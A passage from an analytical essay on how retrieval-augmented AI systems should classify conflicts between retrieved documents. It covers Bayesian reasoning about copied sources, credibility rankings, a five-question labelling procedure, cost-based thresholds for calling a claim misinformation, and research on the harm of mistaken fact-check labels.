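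This rule greatly affects the results. For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 30.5% insufficient and 1.2% refuted. If it had treated every insufficient claim as refuted, the share labelled false would have risen from about 1% to almost 32%.

Even with the rule and three worked examples in its instructions, the checker sometimes marked a claim as refuted when the documents simply didn't mention it. Saeed and Razniewski added software that searched the checker's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts, 2.3% of all refuted verdicts, to insufficient. A human annotator then reviewed a sample and agreed with 27 of 33 refuted verdicts based on Wikipedia and 7 of 10 based on other websites, the lowest rates of agreement for any verdict. The sample is small, but it suggests that a careful reader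 would disagree with perhaps a fifth of the checker's refutations.

When retrieved documents disagree, an explicit contradiction is necessary but not sufficient to prove one of them false. *LLMpedia* compares claims with reference material that it assumes to be correct, so a contradiction is enough to show that a claim is false. No document in a retrieved set can be assumed correct in this way. If one page dates the school to 1920 and another to 1850, each refutes the other in *LLMpedia*'s sense, and the system still needs some other way to decide between them.

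### Why counting sources misleads

If three pages date a bridge to 1931 and one dates it to 1932, most readers would favour 1931. They should favour it more strongly if the three pages are independent.

Suppose that one of the two dates is right, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each page is right 80% of the time. If the pages are independent, the probability of this particular split is:

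- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024 if the bridge opened in 1931
- 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064 if it opened in 1932

The first number is 16 times the second, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of 1931, a probability of 94%. Each additional independent page on one side multiplies that side's odds by four.

Now suppose that two of the three pages copied the third. Together they count as one page of evidence, with one page on the other side. The probability of this split is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the bridge opened in 1931 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it opened in 1932. The odds are even, and would stay even if a hundred pages had copied the same original.

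A system will rarely know for certain whether pages copied one another. If copying and independence seem equally likely at the start, the probability is only 61%, which is closer to the 50% for copies than to the 94% for independent pages. This is because copies always agree, whereas independent pages sometimes differ, so the agreement of the three pages raises the probability that they are copies from 50% to about 75%.

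Copying is common on the web, where news sites reprint agency reports and many pages reuse text from Wikipedia. Computer scientists study the problem as part of truth discovery, the task of inferring correct values from many conflicting sources. One of the field's main clues to copying is a shared mistake. A date can be wrong in many ways, so two pages with the same wrong date probably have a common origin.

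Suppose again that pages are right 80% of the time, and that a wrong page is equally likely to give any of ten wrong dates. Two independent pages will both give the correct date 64% of the time, compared with 80% for a page and its copy, so agreement on the correct date is weak evidence of copying. But two independent pages will give the same wrong date only 0.4% of the time, compared with 20% for a page and its copy, so a shared error is 50 times as likely if one page copied the other.

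The system has not yet established which of the disputed dates is wrong, so it has to look for shared mistakes elsewhere in the retrieved passages, such as the same misspelt name. Shared wording is another clue to copying. To imitate an attacker who pollutes search results, Cheng and colleagues altered passages to support a different answer but kept most of the original text. In one example, two passages name different winners of *Britain's Next Top Model* in 2016 but are otherwise identical, including the detail that the winner beat 13 other contestants. A reader can see that one passage derives from the other but can't tell which name is the original.

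Majority voting has also performed badly on real search results. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues collected claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 claims, 51 of them true and 236 false. In the voting test, a model judged each claim five times, using a different passage each time, and the most common answer became the verdict.

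The vote was right 82.93% of the time with each of the three models tested, compared with 82.23% for rejecting every claim. Its F1 score, which weights true and false claims equally, was only 49.07. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that the vote accepted just two of the 51 true claims.

Ge and colleagues attribute the weakness of voting to misleading pages that outnumber reliable ones. Another possible cause is that models answered "no" whenever a passage did not mention the claim, so a missing mention counted as a refutation. In either case, a system that relied on this vote would have labelled almost every true claim as misinformation.

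A majority can still be useful if the pages base the same answer on separate sources, for example if one cites a council minute, another a contemporary photograph and a third an engineer's diary. The evidence is then the three records, however many pages repeat them.

### Credibility rankings as outside knowledge

The main objection is that ranking sources by credibility itself relies on outside knowledge. If a set contains a page from the BBC and a page from an unknown blog, the documents may not show that the BBC is more reliable. A model that prefers the BBC learned to do so in training, and the rule forbids it to use knowledge from training to settle the disputed fact. The strict prompt contains this tension, because it bans outside facts but also lists the types of source that count as highly credible.

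No system can read documents without outside knowledge such as English, arithmetic and the calendar. The *Prison Break* check also used the fact that many series air weekly. The rule against outside knowledge therefore makes sense only as a ban on using remembered facts to settle the disputed claim. Reputation is hard to classify under this rule, because a model's view that a website is unreliable may be little more than a memory that the site's claims were false.

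The objection also matters less when the set contains one of the stronger kinds of evidence. Ge and colleagues illustrate the need for credibility ratings with a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of comments by President Macron. A page from Mehr News Agency repeats a report that he had quit. A BBC page quotes Pogba calling such reports "total fake" and describes his plans for legal action. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, flags Mehr as untrustworthy.

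But the contents of the two pages are nearly enough to answer the question without the rating. Pogba knows whether he has retired, and he is responding directly to the report that Mehr repeats. Mehr's page attributes the story to other reports and does not quote him. A reader who could not see the publishers' names would still have good reason to believe the denial, provided the BBC's quotation is genuine. Assuming that it is requires some trust in the BBC, but far less than believing its account only because the BBC published it.

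When the passages contain no such evidence, a designer can publish a ranking, supply ratings with the documents, or not rank sources at all.

A published ranking of sources is still outside knowledge, but the reader can inspect it, and the designer chose it before the disagreement arose. Saeed and Razniewski list scores for 133 web domains on a scale from 0 to 100. Britannica scores 100, Reuters 94, the BBC 93 and WebMD 72. Unlisted .edu, .gov and .org sites get 70 by default, and other unlisted secure sites get 35. The system reads full pages only from sites that score at least 60.

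These defaults are crude. Almost anyone can register a .org address, so an unknown campaign group scores only two points below WebMD, while a specialist with a .com address falls below the threshold. That may be acceptable for choosing reference material, as Saeed and Razniewski do. But the scores would be a poor way to decide between two conflicting dates, and the one-point difference between Reuters and the BBC would be meaningless for that purpose.

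Ratings supplied as metadata are part of the system's input, so it can cite them. Ge and colleagues tested this by attaching a description of the publisher to each passage, taken from Media Bias/Fact Check where available. On the 287 claims, this raised the F1 scores of three models by 0.3 to 2.7 points when the models answered directly. When Ge and colleagues instead used credibility scores to choose the passages, F1 fell by 3.4 to 6.2 points. They suggest that the most credible sources do not always have the most relevant evidence.

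Ratings did not help people much either. Four researchers who judged claims from the same collection were right 49.45% of the time without ratings and 50.34% with them, although they saw only 20 claims. The objection also applies to metadata, since someone has to decide that Media Bias/Fact Check is a good judge of publishers, but at least the system's designer makes that decision openly.

The strictest way to follow the rule is not to rank sources at all. Hou and colleagues score an answer as fully correct only if it reports both contradictory claims and prefers neither. This suits their material because it all comes from Wikipedia. On the open web, however, anyone who can get a fabricated page into the search results can make an established fact look disputed, because the system will report the fabrication alongside the truth.

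A published ranking or supplied metadata is therefore a reasonable way to weigh documents, but reputation alone is a weak basis for the misinformation label. The earlier formula for disagreements between memory and documents also applies to two documents. If one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent, the better source is right in 86% of their disagreements. A system that always labelled the other source misinformation would call a true claim false in one of every seven disagreements. A prompt can let the system use source quality to choose which date to give first, but still require evidence about the date itself before the system labels the other one false.

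## Ruling out the other explanations of a disagreement first

A system should rule out the other reasons for the disagreement before it looks for proof that a claim is false, because misinformation is the only one of the five labels that treats a source as wrong from the start.

Cattan and colleagues define the labels one by one, and Mishra and colleagues add rules for choosing between labels that are easy to confuse. Their definitions and rules can be combined into five questions, asked in this order:

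| Question | What to look for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the documents answer the same question about the same thing? | The subject, event, measure and place behind each answer | If not, complementary information, after setting aside documents that do not answer the query |
| 2. Could one person accept all the answers? | Differences in wording, detail or conditions | If so, no conflict or complementary information |
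| 3. Were the answers true at different times? | Dates, and a fact that can change | If so, outdated information |
| 4. Is the matter contested among informed people? | Reasons, studies or a reported debate on both sides | If so, conflicting opinions or research outcomes |
| 5. Does the set show one claim to be false? | A correction, a primary record or other proof | If so, misinformation; if not, unresolved |

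A set of retrieved documents often contains more than one disagreement, but Mishra and colleagues allow only one label for all the relevant documents. The system can reasonably set aside the disagreements that each question explains and pass the rest to the next question. The label then comes from the question that explains the last remaining disagreement. If the system stopped at the first explanation it found, one outdated page could cause it to miss a false one.

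Sorting disagreements in this way also improves the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (*ConflictRAG*, 2026) built a system that sorts conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion types and handles each differently. They tested it on 500 questions, and GPT-4o had inserted a conflict into the documents for most of them. When they removed the sorting step and treated every conflict as factual, the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%.

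### Different things under one question

Cattan and colleagues searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. At least two of these dates look wrong from the snippets alone. The full articles show that the dates refer to different parts of Toyota's history, such as its various divisions and first car releases. This is why the researchers added a longer passage from each page to Google's snippet.

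A system can check whether two answers conflict by writing each one as a full sentence. "1937" and "1955" look incompatible, but "the company began in 1937" and "the company released this model in 1955" can both be true. If a passage is too short to supply the full sentence, the system should fetch more of the page. If that isn't possible, it cannot determine whether the documents contradict each other and has no basis for calling either one false.

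Some documents mention the subject without answering the question. One search result for "When did the Titanic set sail?" reports that the ship dropped anchor at Queenstown on 11 April 1912. A system that only compared dates would find a conflict with the pages that give 10 April as the departure date. Cattan and colleagues disregard the Queenstown page and label the search results "no conflict".

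Two people can also share a name. A search for what Peter Cusack is known for may return documents about a musician in the quartet Alterations and a rugby league player for the Sydney Roosters. Yang and colleagues put such cases in a separate type, ambiguity. Under the five labels, these cases are complementary information, and the answer should describe both men.

### Answers that one person could accept

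Opposite answers are sometimes compatible. For the question "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?", one passage suggests that bus lanes might make the bus faster, and another cites a study that found that driving is twice as fast in the United States. Cattan and colleagues classify these as complementary, since the answer depends on the city.

Definitions can also make consistent statements look contradictory. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tests whether language models notice contradictions in tax cases. The more accurate models caught 95–97% of conflicts in which a couple filed both jointly and separately for the same year, but only 30–59% of conflicts about the number of dependents, such as a taxpayer who has a child but claims no dependents. Some of the apparent misses were correct, because a child counts as a dependent only if tests of age and financial support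 are met.

The opposite mistake is to invent a difference that makes everyone right, since almost any two claims can be reconciled with enough assumptions. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions between biomedical abstracts, has a useful rule for this. Annotators should prefer the label "contextual contradiction" when the text gives a concrete difference, such as different patients or study conditions, that could account for the disagreement. They keep "direct contradiction" for claims that remain incompatible under matched conditions.

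The *Prison Break* question shows why a difference used to explain a disagreement should appear in the documents. Cattan and colleagues reject an answer in which season 5 premiered on April 4, 2017 and "was released" on May 30. This answer would be reasonable if either passage mentioned a separate release, such as on disc. Neither does, so the model's unsupported distinction hides an error.

### Answers from different times

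The retrieved pages give the current number of countries with same-sex marriage as 35, 37 and 38, which can't all be right. But the page with 35 names the countries it adds to its 2022 total, so the number has been rising, and 37 and 38 are probably later counts. A reader can work this out from the retrieved documents without remembering which countries have changed their laws.

The difference between 37 and 38 is harder to explain, because neither quoted passage contains a date. One number may be a later count, or the two pages may use different counting rules, for example for countries where only part of the territory allows such marriages. Publication dates would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, the retrieved documents contain no proof that either page was wrong when it was published.

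Time can explain a disagreement only if the fact itself can change. The year a bridge opened cannot change, so if two pages give different years, the pages' dates do not explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues give the example of vitamin D guidelines that recommended 400 international units in 2010 and 600–800 in 2020. If the question is what the guidelines recommend, the older figure is outdated. But the amount the human body needs presumably did not change in those ten years, so if the question is about that amount, the two figures are better treated as conflicting research outcomes.

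Working out the order of events may take some arithmetic. In an invented case from Yang and colleagues, the question is which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. Another, dated December 2038, reports that he has completed 14 years at Macquarie University, so he must have been at Macquarie since 2024, including in 2030. Yang and colleagues classify 93.5% of their temporal conflicts as needing at least two steps of reasoning.

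### Two rules for separating outdated from false

Mishra and colleagues use the outdated label when a change over time, or a superseded fact, best explains the disagreement. The test of Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is whether all the evidence was once true. The two rules agree on ordinary cases but not on some difficult ones:

| Disagreement | Mishra and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
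|---|---|---|
| A 2022 page was right when it appeared, and a 2024 page has a newer figure | Outdated | Temporal |
| A 2025 page repeats a figure that stopped being right in 2023 | Outdated | Unclear |
| Two pages give different opening years for a bridge, with no other evidence | Conflicting opinions | Misinformation |

The 2025 page is hard to classify because Yang and colleagues word their test in two ways. The old figure passes the first version, which asks whether the evidence "holds true at some time point". It fails the second, which describes temporal evidence as true at "its own time point", if that means the date of the page. "Outdated" is the better label here because it leads to the same current answer, is a milder accusation, and doesn't require the system to know when the page was written.

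Mishra and colleagues' rule suits a system that has only the retrieved documents, because a reader can judge which explanation fits them best. For dataset builders who already know the facts, Yang and colleagues' test is suitable.

In the prompt of Mishra and colleagues, part of the definition of outdated information is that newer statements "contradict or supersede older factual claims". Read literally, this means that if two pages gave different years for a bridge's opening, the older page would count as outdated, even though that year cannot change. A prompt should also require that the fact be one that can change.

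### Matters that informed people dispute

For the question "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?", one passage reports that a few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin requirements in patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. Another does not recommend the diet for people with diabetes, and a third describes intermittent fasting as an effective treatment for type 2.

Type of diabetes doesn't explain the conflict, because the first passage covers both types. The passages could still be compatible, since fasting could reduce a patient's need for insulin and yet be too risky to recommend to everyone. Cattan and colleagues nevertheless label the set "conflicting opinions or research outcomes", which seems reasonable because the passages support different overall judgements of whether fasting is beneficial. They also admit that the boundaries between some labels are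 subtle. But "misinformation" would be wrong whether the reader judged the passages compatible or conflicting, because none of them proves another false.

A question can be contested even if it has a single true answer. Cattan and colleagues classify the origin of the hot dog under conflicting opinions, and the answer they approve describes a debate among historians and rival claims by Frankfurt and Vienna. The sausage presumably has one true origin, but the surviving evidence supports more than one account.

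The bridge is different because the two pages give different years without offering reasons or mentioning a dispute, and their writers would probably agree if they looked at the same record. A system should therefore look for signs of an actual debate in the documents before it labels a matter contested. One dissenting page is not enough if it offers no evidence.

This question is probably the hardest of the five to apply. Wang and colleagues' classifier scored 0.685 out of 1 on opinion conflicts, compared with 0.798 on factual and 0.823 on temporal ones. They attribute the lower score to the unclear boundary between fact and opinion.

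### When no label fits

The two bridge pages get no label from any of the five questions, so the rules of Mishra and colleagues classify them as conflicting opinions by default. The answer then correctly includes both dates, but it presents a factual error as a viewpoint. If it says that "sources hold different views" on the opening year, a reader may assume that historians have studied the question and disagree. Saying instead that the two pages contradict each other and that neither gives evidence would show the reader that a newspaper archive might settle the matter.

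Alternatively, the system could identify misinformation by elimination. If the disagreement is not about scope, time or opinion, at least one of the dates must be false, and the definition by Cattan and colleagues requires only that. But the system cannot disregard or correct a false claim without knowing which one it is. It would probably use its own memory to choose, which breaks the rule of using only retrieved evidence.

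Wang and colleagues avoid the gap with a system that always chooses one source. It ranks the sources in a factual conflict by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. On 200 factual conflicts, its choice matched the human judgement 82.7% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a random choice. That is good enough for deciding which answer to put first, but if the system also labelled the claim it rejected as false, it would be wrong about one time in six.

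*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim in an answer against each document separately. It records a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it, without deciding which is right. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of 1,280 conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. This shows that a model can detect contradictions reliably without choosing a side, but not that it can recognise which ones are unresolved, because the conflicts also included disputed opinions and ambiguous names.

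An open verdict also leaves room for later evidence. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory system tested on 140 cases in which two reports put the same object in different places, with no sign of which was more recent or authoritative. A later check settled the matter. The system stored both reports as contested and answered correctly 97.9% of the time after the check. Graphiti, a rival system, usually chose between the reports as they arrived and was right only 39.3% of the time after the check. A store that kept all the text detected most of the conflicts but was right 57.1% of the time afterwards. Recording that a question is open therefore seems to help more than merely keeping both documents.

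Sometimes no later evidence will arrive to settle a disagreement. *LegalWiz* (2025), a method for generating contradictory legal documents, separates contradictions that a search should be able to settle from those that it can't. If one clause requires 30 days' notice of termination and another requires 90, a statute that mandates 90 days would settle the matter. Without such a statute, someone has to interpret the documents. An "unresolved" verdict is more useful if it specifies whether the disagreement needs more evidence or interpretation.

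There is also a good reason not to add a sixth label. Cattan and colleagues gave their annotators an "Other" option for conflicts that fitted none of the types, and the annotators never used it across the 458 queries. The researchers take this as a sign that their list is complete. But their definition of conflicting opinions includes a lack of historical consensus, so an annotator could have put an unsettled date there instead of under "Other".

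The human review by Mishra and colleagues suggests that the existing boundary between conflicting opinions and misinformation is uncertain. A panel of language models had labelled 943 sets, 158 as conflicting opinions and 20 as misinformation. The counts in the reviewers' first-pass labels were 120 and 31, the largest relative differences of any label. These totals do not show how many sets moved directly from one label to the other, or how many were unresolved factual contradictions.

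In practice, a model might use "unresolved" whenever a set of documents was difficult. In *Solving versus Verifying*, the model that checked tax cases could report that information was "missing", and it used this label most often even for cases with no inserted contradiction. If "unresolved" became a similar default, the system would miss proof that was in the documents.

On balance, the verdict is worth having if the system has to justify it. The system should quote the incompatible claims, explain why scope, time and expert debate do not account for the conflict, and name the kind of evidence that would settle it. A designer who needs to keep the five labels to compare results with existing benchmarks can record "unresolved" in a separate field.

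A model that cannot resolve a disagreement between documents should still answer, because a reader who gets two possible dates is better informed than one who gets none. An unresolved set both supports and refutes the claim, so it does not fit the label "not enough information", which describes a set that does neither. Mishra and colleagues instruct their models that disagreement alone is no reason to abstain.

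### A constructed example

The following set is constructed, and the lighthouse does not exist. The query is "How many steps are there inside Skerrin lighthouse?"

| Snippet | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Travel blog, May 2024 | "I counted 187 steps from the door to the lamp room." |
| B | Another travel blog, June 2024 | "There are 178 steps from the door to the lamp room." |
| C | Guidebook, 1998 | "The lighthouse has 162 steps." |
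| D | Walking guide, 2022 | "A path with 240 steps leads from the harbour to the lighthouse." |
| E | Tourist leaflet, 2023 | "The new staircase, built in 2001, has more than 170 steps." |

1. **Same thing?** D is about the path outside, so it does not answer the query. The system sets it aside.
2. **Compatible?** E fits both 178 and 187. But A and B count between the same two points, so no one could accept both.
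3. **Different times?** C is older than the new staircase mentioned in E, so 162 is outdated. A and B appeared a month apart, and nothing in the set suggests any building work in between.
4. **Contested?** Anyone can count steps, and neither blog mentions a dispute or another way of counting.
5. **Proof?** One of the bloggers may have reversed two digits, but 187 could have become 178 as easily as the other way round. A's writer reports counting the steps, which is a slight reason to prefer 187, but people miscount long staircases.

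The verdict is "unresolved". A good answer would give 187 and 178 as conflicting recent figures, perhaps with 187 first, and add that 162 refers to the old staircase. If the system had only the five labels, it would have to call this a conflict of opinions, even though the number of steps in a building is a matter of fact.

The label changes to misinformation if E is replaced with the builder's record from 2001, which says, "The new staircase has 11 flights of 17 steps between the door and the lamp room." That makes 187 steps, so the record independently supports A. The set now contains proof against B's claim of 178 steps, and reversed digits explain B's error.

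If the original leaflet is kept but B reads "After nine steps at the entrance, there are 178 more to the lamp room," the total is again 187. A and B then agree, so there is no accusation of misinformation. The only remaining disagreement is with the 1998 guidebook, and the label for that is outdated information.

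## How sure to be before using the label, and why doubt favours other labels

Evidence in a retrieved set is rarely conclusive. Even in the *Prison Break* example, both pages could be right. In their strict prompt, Jain and colleagues tell a model to use the misinformation label "sparingly" but don't specify how sure it should be. A designer can work out a threshold from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

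### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability, given the retrieved documents, that a claim is false. If the system labels the claim misinformation, it makes a mistake when the claim is true, which has probability 1 − *p*. Call the cost of this false accusation *A*. If the system does not use the label, it makes a mistake when the claim is false. Call the cost of this missed falsehood *M*. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, the average costs are:

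- (1 − *p*)*A* for using the label
- *pM* for not using it

The label is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, then *A* = 9, *M* = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Only the ratio of *A* to *M* matters, so *A* = 90 and *M* = 10 also give 0.9.

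Some cases from earlier sections are above 0.9 and others are below it. If two bridge pages give different years and there is no other evidence, each year has at most an even chance of being right. When a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts one that is right 60% of the time, the weaker source is wrong in 86% of cases, which is not enough. Three independent pages against one give 94%, which is enough, but the figure drops to 61% if the three may have copied one another.

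*M* also depends on which other label the system would give a false claim. If it labels the claim "outdated", the reader still gets the current answer, and the false figure appears only as an older one. That harm is small, so *M* might be 0.5 and the threshold 0.95. If it labels the claim "complementary", the false claim becomes part of the answer. *M* might then be 3, which lowers the threshold to 0.75. If the system can't decide between "misinformation" and "outdated", it should therefore usually choose "outdated", because the misinformation label would hardly improve the answer.

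### Adding a third choice

A system can also decline to decide, which researchers call the reject option. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theoretical paper, traces the idea to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. When documents disagree, the equivalent is the "unresolved" verdict.

This verdict has a cost too, because the reader does not get a definite answer. Call it *U*, and suppose for now that it is the same whether the claim is true or false. With *A* = 9, *M* = 3 and *U* = 0.6, the system has three choices:

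- Label the claim misinformation, at an average cost of 9(1 − *p*). This is less than 0.6 when *p* is above 1 − 0.6/9, or 0.93.
- Treat the claim as sound and use it in the answer, at an average cost of 3*p*. This is less than 0.6 when *p* is below 0.6/3, or 0.2.
- Return "unresolved", at a cost of 0.6. This is the cheapest choice between 0.2 and 0.93.

If the system had to choose between the first two labels, the threshold would be 0.75. At that point, either label has an average loss of 2.25, almost four times that of "unresolved".

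In general, the band runs from *U*/*M* to 1 − *U*/*A*. It moves as follows when the costs change:

| *A* | *M* | *U* | Treat as sound below | Label misinformation above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A more harmful false accusation raises only the upper limit, and a more harmful missed falsehood lowers only the lower one. So if an "unresolved" verdict does little harm, giving more weight to missed falsehoods should make the system slower to trust claims, but no quicker to call them false. As the harm of an "unresolved" verdict increases, the band between the limits narrows from both sides and disappears at *U* = *AM*/(*A* + *M*), which is 2.25 here.

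The system decides this separately for each claim. With the two unequal sources, it can treat the better source's claim as sound, because that claim has only a 14% chance of being false, but it cannot label the rival claim misinformation.

### Where the numbers come from

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice. The objection applies to a language model reading web pages, because the model can write "0.93" beside its verdicts without 93% of them being right.

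Applying the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which either error carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2, so the system should answer when its probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. This lets a designer state the threshold as a list of acceptable evidence. A publisher's correction or a primary record of the event will usually put the rival claim above 0.93, while reputation alone usually won't. Someone would still have to check this on examples with known answers.

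The penalties are also guesses, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. If *U* is 0.6, doubling *A* from 6 to 12 raises the upper limit only from 0.90 to 0.95. It may be easier to ask how many needless "unresolved" verdicts would be as bad as one false accusation. An answer of 15 gives an upper limit of 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. *Answer or Abstain* sets its penalties this way, with 1 for an abstention and *K* for an error.

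A designer who thinks a false accusation is only two or three times as bad as a missed case of misinformation would set a much lower threshold, so the case for using the label cautiously depends on whether false accusations are much worse than that.

### Harm to the source

Wrongly labelling a source as misinformation hurts a publisher that got its facts right. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, cites a finding by Hameleers and Marquart that maliciously assigned misinformation labels can make authentic content seem less credible.

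Readers respond to labels from many sources. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), warnings attributed to an AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform all reduced trust in false posts, and the AI's warnings had a slightly larger effect than the others. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "False" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.23 standard deviations. Even "AI-Generated", which doesn't mean a claim is false, reduced belief by 0.14.

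These effects are modest, but the readers in such experiments could still see the post and judge it for themselves. An AI answer may omit the page, and the publisher probably never finds out and cannot reply.

Missing a falsehood is also unfair to the publisher who got the date right, because the system then presents its page as equal to one with the wrong date. A system can limit the damage of a mistaken label by naming the claim it rejects instead of criticising the publisher. Harm to sources is a reason to set *A* above *M*, but hardly nine times as high.

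### Readers who stop believing true reports

The most relevant experiment on readers is in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favourable to each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact checks, human fact checks, ChatGPT 3.5 fact checks, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact checks.

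ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13. The table compares belief in the headlines among people who had to see its fact checks with belief among those who saw none.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change reported |
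| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change reported |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 percentage points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 percentage points |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change reported |

So the mistaken accusations changed people's minds, but the correct ones had no comparable benefit. Participants may already have doubted most of the false headlines, which would leave little room for improvement. Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not significantly change discernment, the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believe. Human fact checks widened it by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

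ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and it judged these headlines without searching. Newer systems make fewer mistakes when they have good documents. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Web search improved the results only moderately, but summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the models' scores by 233% on average. Better evidence makes mislabelling rarer, but it does not reduce the harm done each time a report is mislabelled.

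People also seem to need more help believing true news than doubting false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental papers covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A system that wrongly calls true reports false strengthens readers' existing tendency to doubt true news.

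Efforts against misinformation may add to this general doubt. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical. However, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cautions that general scepticism in such studies could be an artefact of their design.

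Models can also become too suspicious. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate claims about recent events from 1 to 7 while role-playing survey respondents. After the model read a briefing on common persuasion tactics in misinformation, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims did not fall. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false, the model rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had without any briefing.

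The human version of the experiment had 749 participants, and none of the briefings reduced their belief in true claims. Warning people about misinformation therefore doesn't always make them sceptical of true claims. But a prompt that lists signs of a false claim should still include a reminder of this kind, since emotional language and appeals to authority are common in accurate articles.

### Who has to prove what

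The burden of proof determines the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. Professional fact-checkers do not agree that the accuser should bear it, although that is a natural view.

PolitiFact rates statements by American politicians on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Its staff try to check what a politician says, but "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement" (Adair, *Principles of PolitiFact*, 2013). Later, three editors and the reporter discuss questions such as "Did the speaker prove the statement to be true?" and the editors then vote (*How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, 2019, from the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL).

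This policy can lead to a severe verdict on a claim that nobody has disproved. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Senator Harry Reid said that someone had told him Mitt Romney paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, pointed out that nobody could know whether the implied charge was true until someone produced evidence. PolitiFact still rated Reid's claim "Pants on Fire", which it defines as not accurate and ridiculous.

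Other fact-checkers have a separate rating for such claims. Snopes uses "Unproven" when "the evidence is inconclusive or self-contradictory", as with a story that 200 Nebraska farmers stayed silent at an auction so that a man could get his family's farm back. AAP FactCheck's *Verdicts* defines the same rating as "not enough evidence to determine the claim's accuracy", and 211 Check, in South Sudan, uses it when public evidence "neither proves nor disproves the statement". Of the three, only Snopes explicitly includes contradictory evidence, the usual situation when retrieved documents disagree.

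Africa Check advises, in guidance reproduced in a course by #defyhatenow, that when someone offers no evidence for a statement, this "makes it harder to check but does not prove it wrong".

Some fact-checkers also use compromise ratings. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* uses "Unfounded" to criticise people for statements that evidence can neither confirm nor disprove. The Nigerian site Dubawa puts "insufficient evidence" under "misleading", alongside claims that lack context. That seems harsh for a claim that is only unverifiable, and a reader who sees the main rating but not the explanation may assume that Dubawa found something wrong with the claim.

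PolitiFact's policy makes sense for politicians because they choose what to say, they can usually be expected to know their evidence, and a reporter can ask them for it. These reasons don't apply to a retrieved passage a few hundred words long. Its author may have given a source three paragraphs later, and the system normally can't ask. The policy would count against both dates on the two bridge pages, 1931 and 1932, because neither page gives evidence, even though one of the dates may well be right.

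However, a system that calls a claim false is making a factual statement of its own. PolitiFact's reasoning then supports a strict rule that the system should be able to provide its evidence and, if it has none, should use the equivalent of "Unproven".

Fact-checkers also have safeguards that an AI answer usually lacks. At 211 Check, three people deliberate on each rating and vote if they disagree. PolitiFact corrects the original article when it finds a mistake, and reconvenes its panel if the mistake is serious. A system that answers a person once generally has no way to reach them later, so a mistaken accusation will probably go uncorrected.

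### A verdict that readers can check

PolitiFact publishes a list of sources with each rating so that readers can "judge for themselves whether they agree with the ruling". A system that labels a claim false can let readers do this too by quoting the claim and the passage that disproves it.

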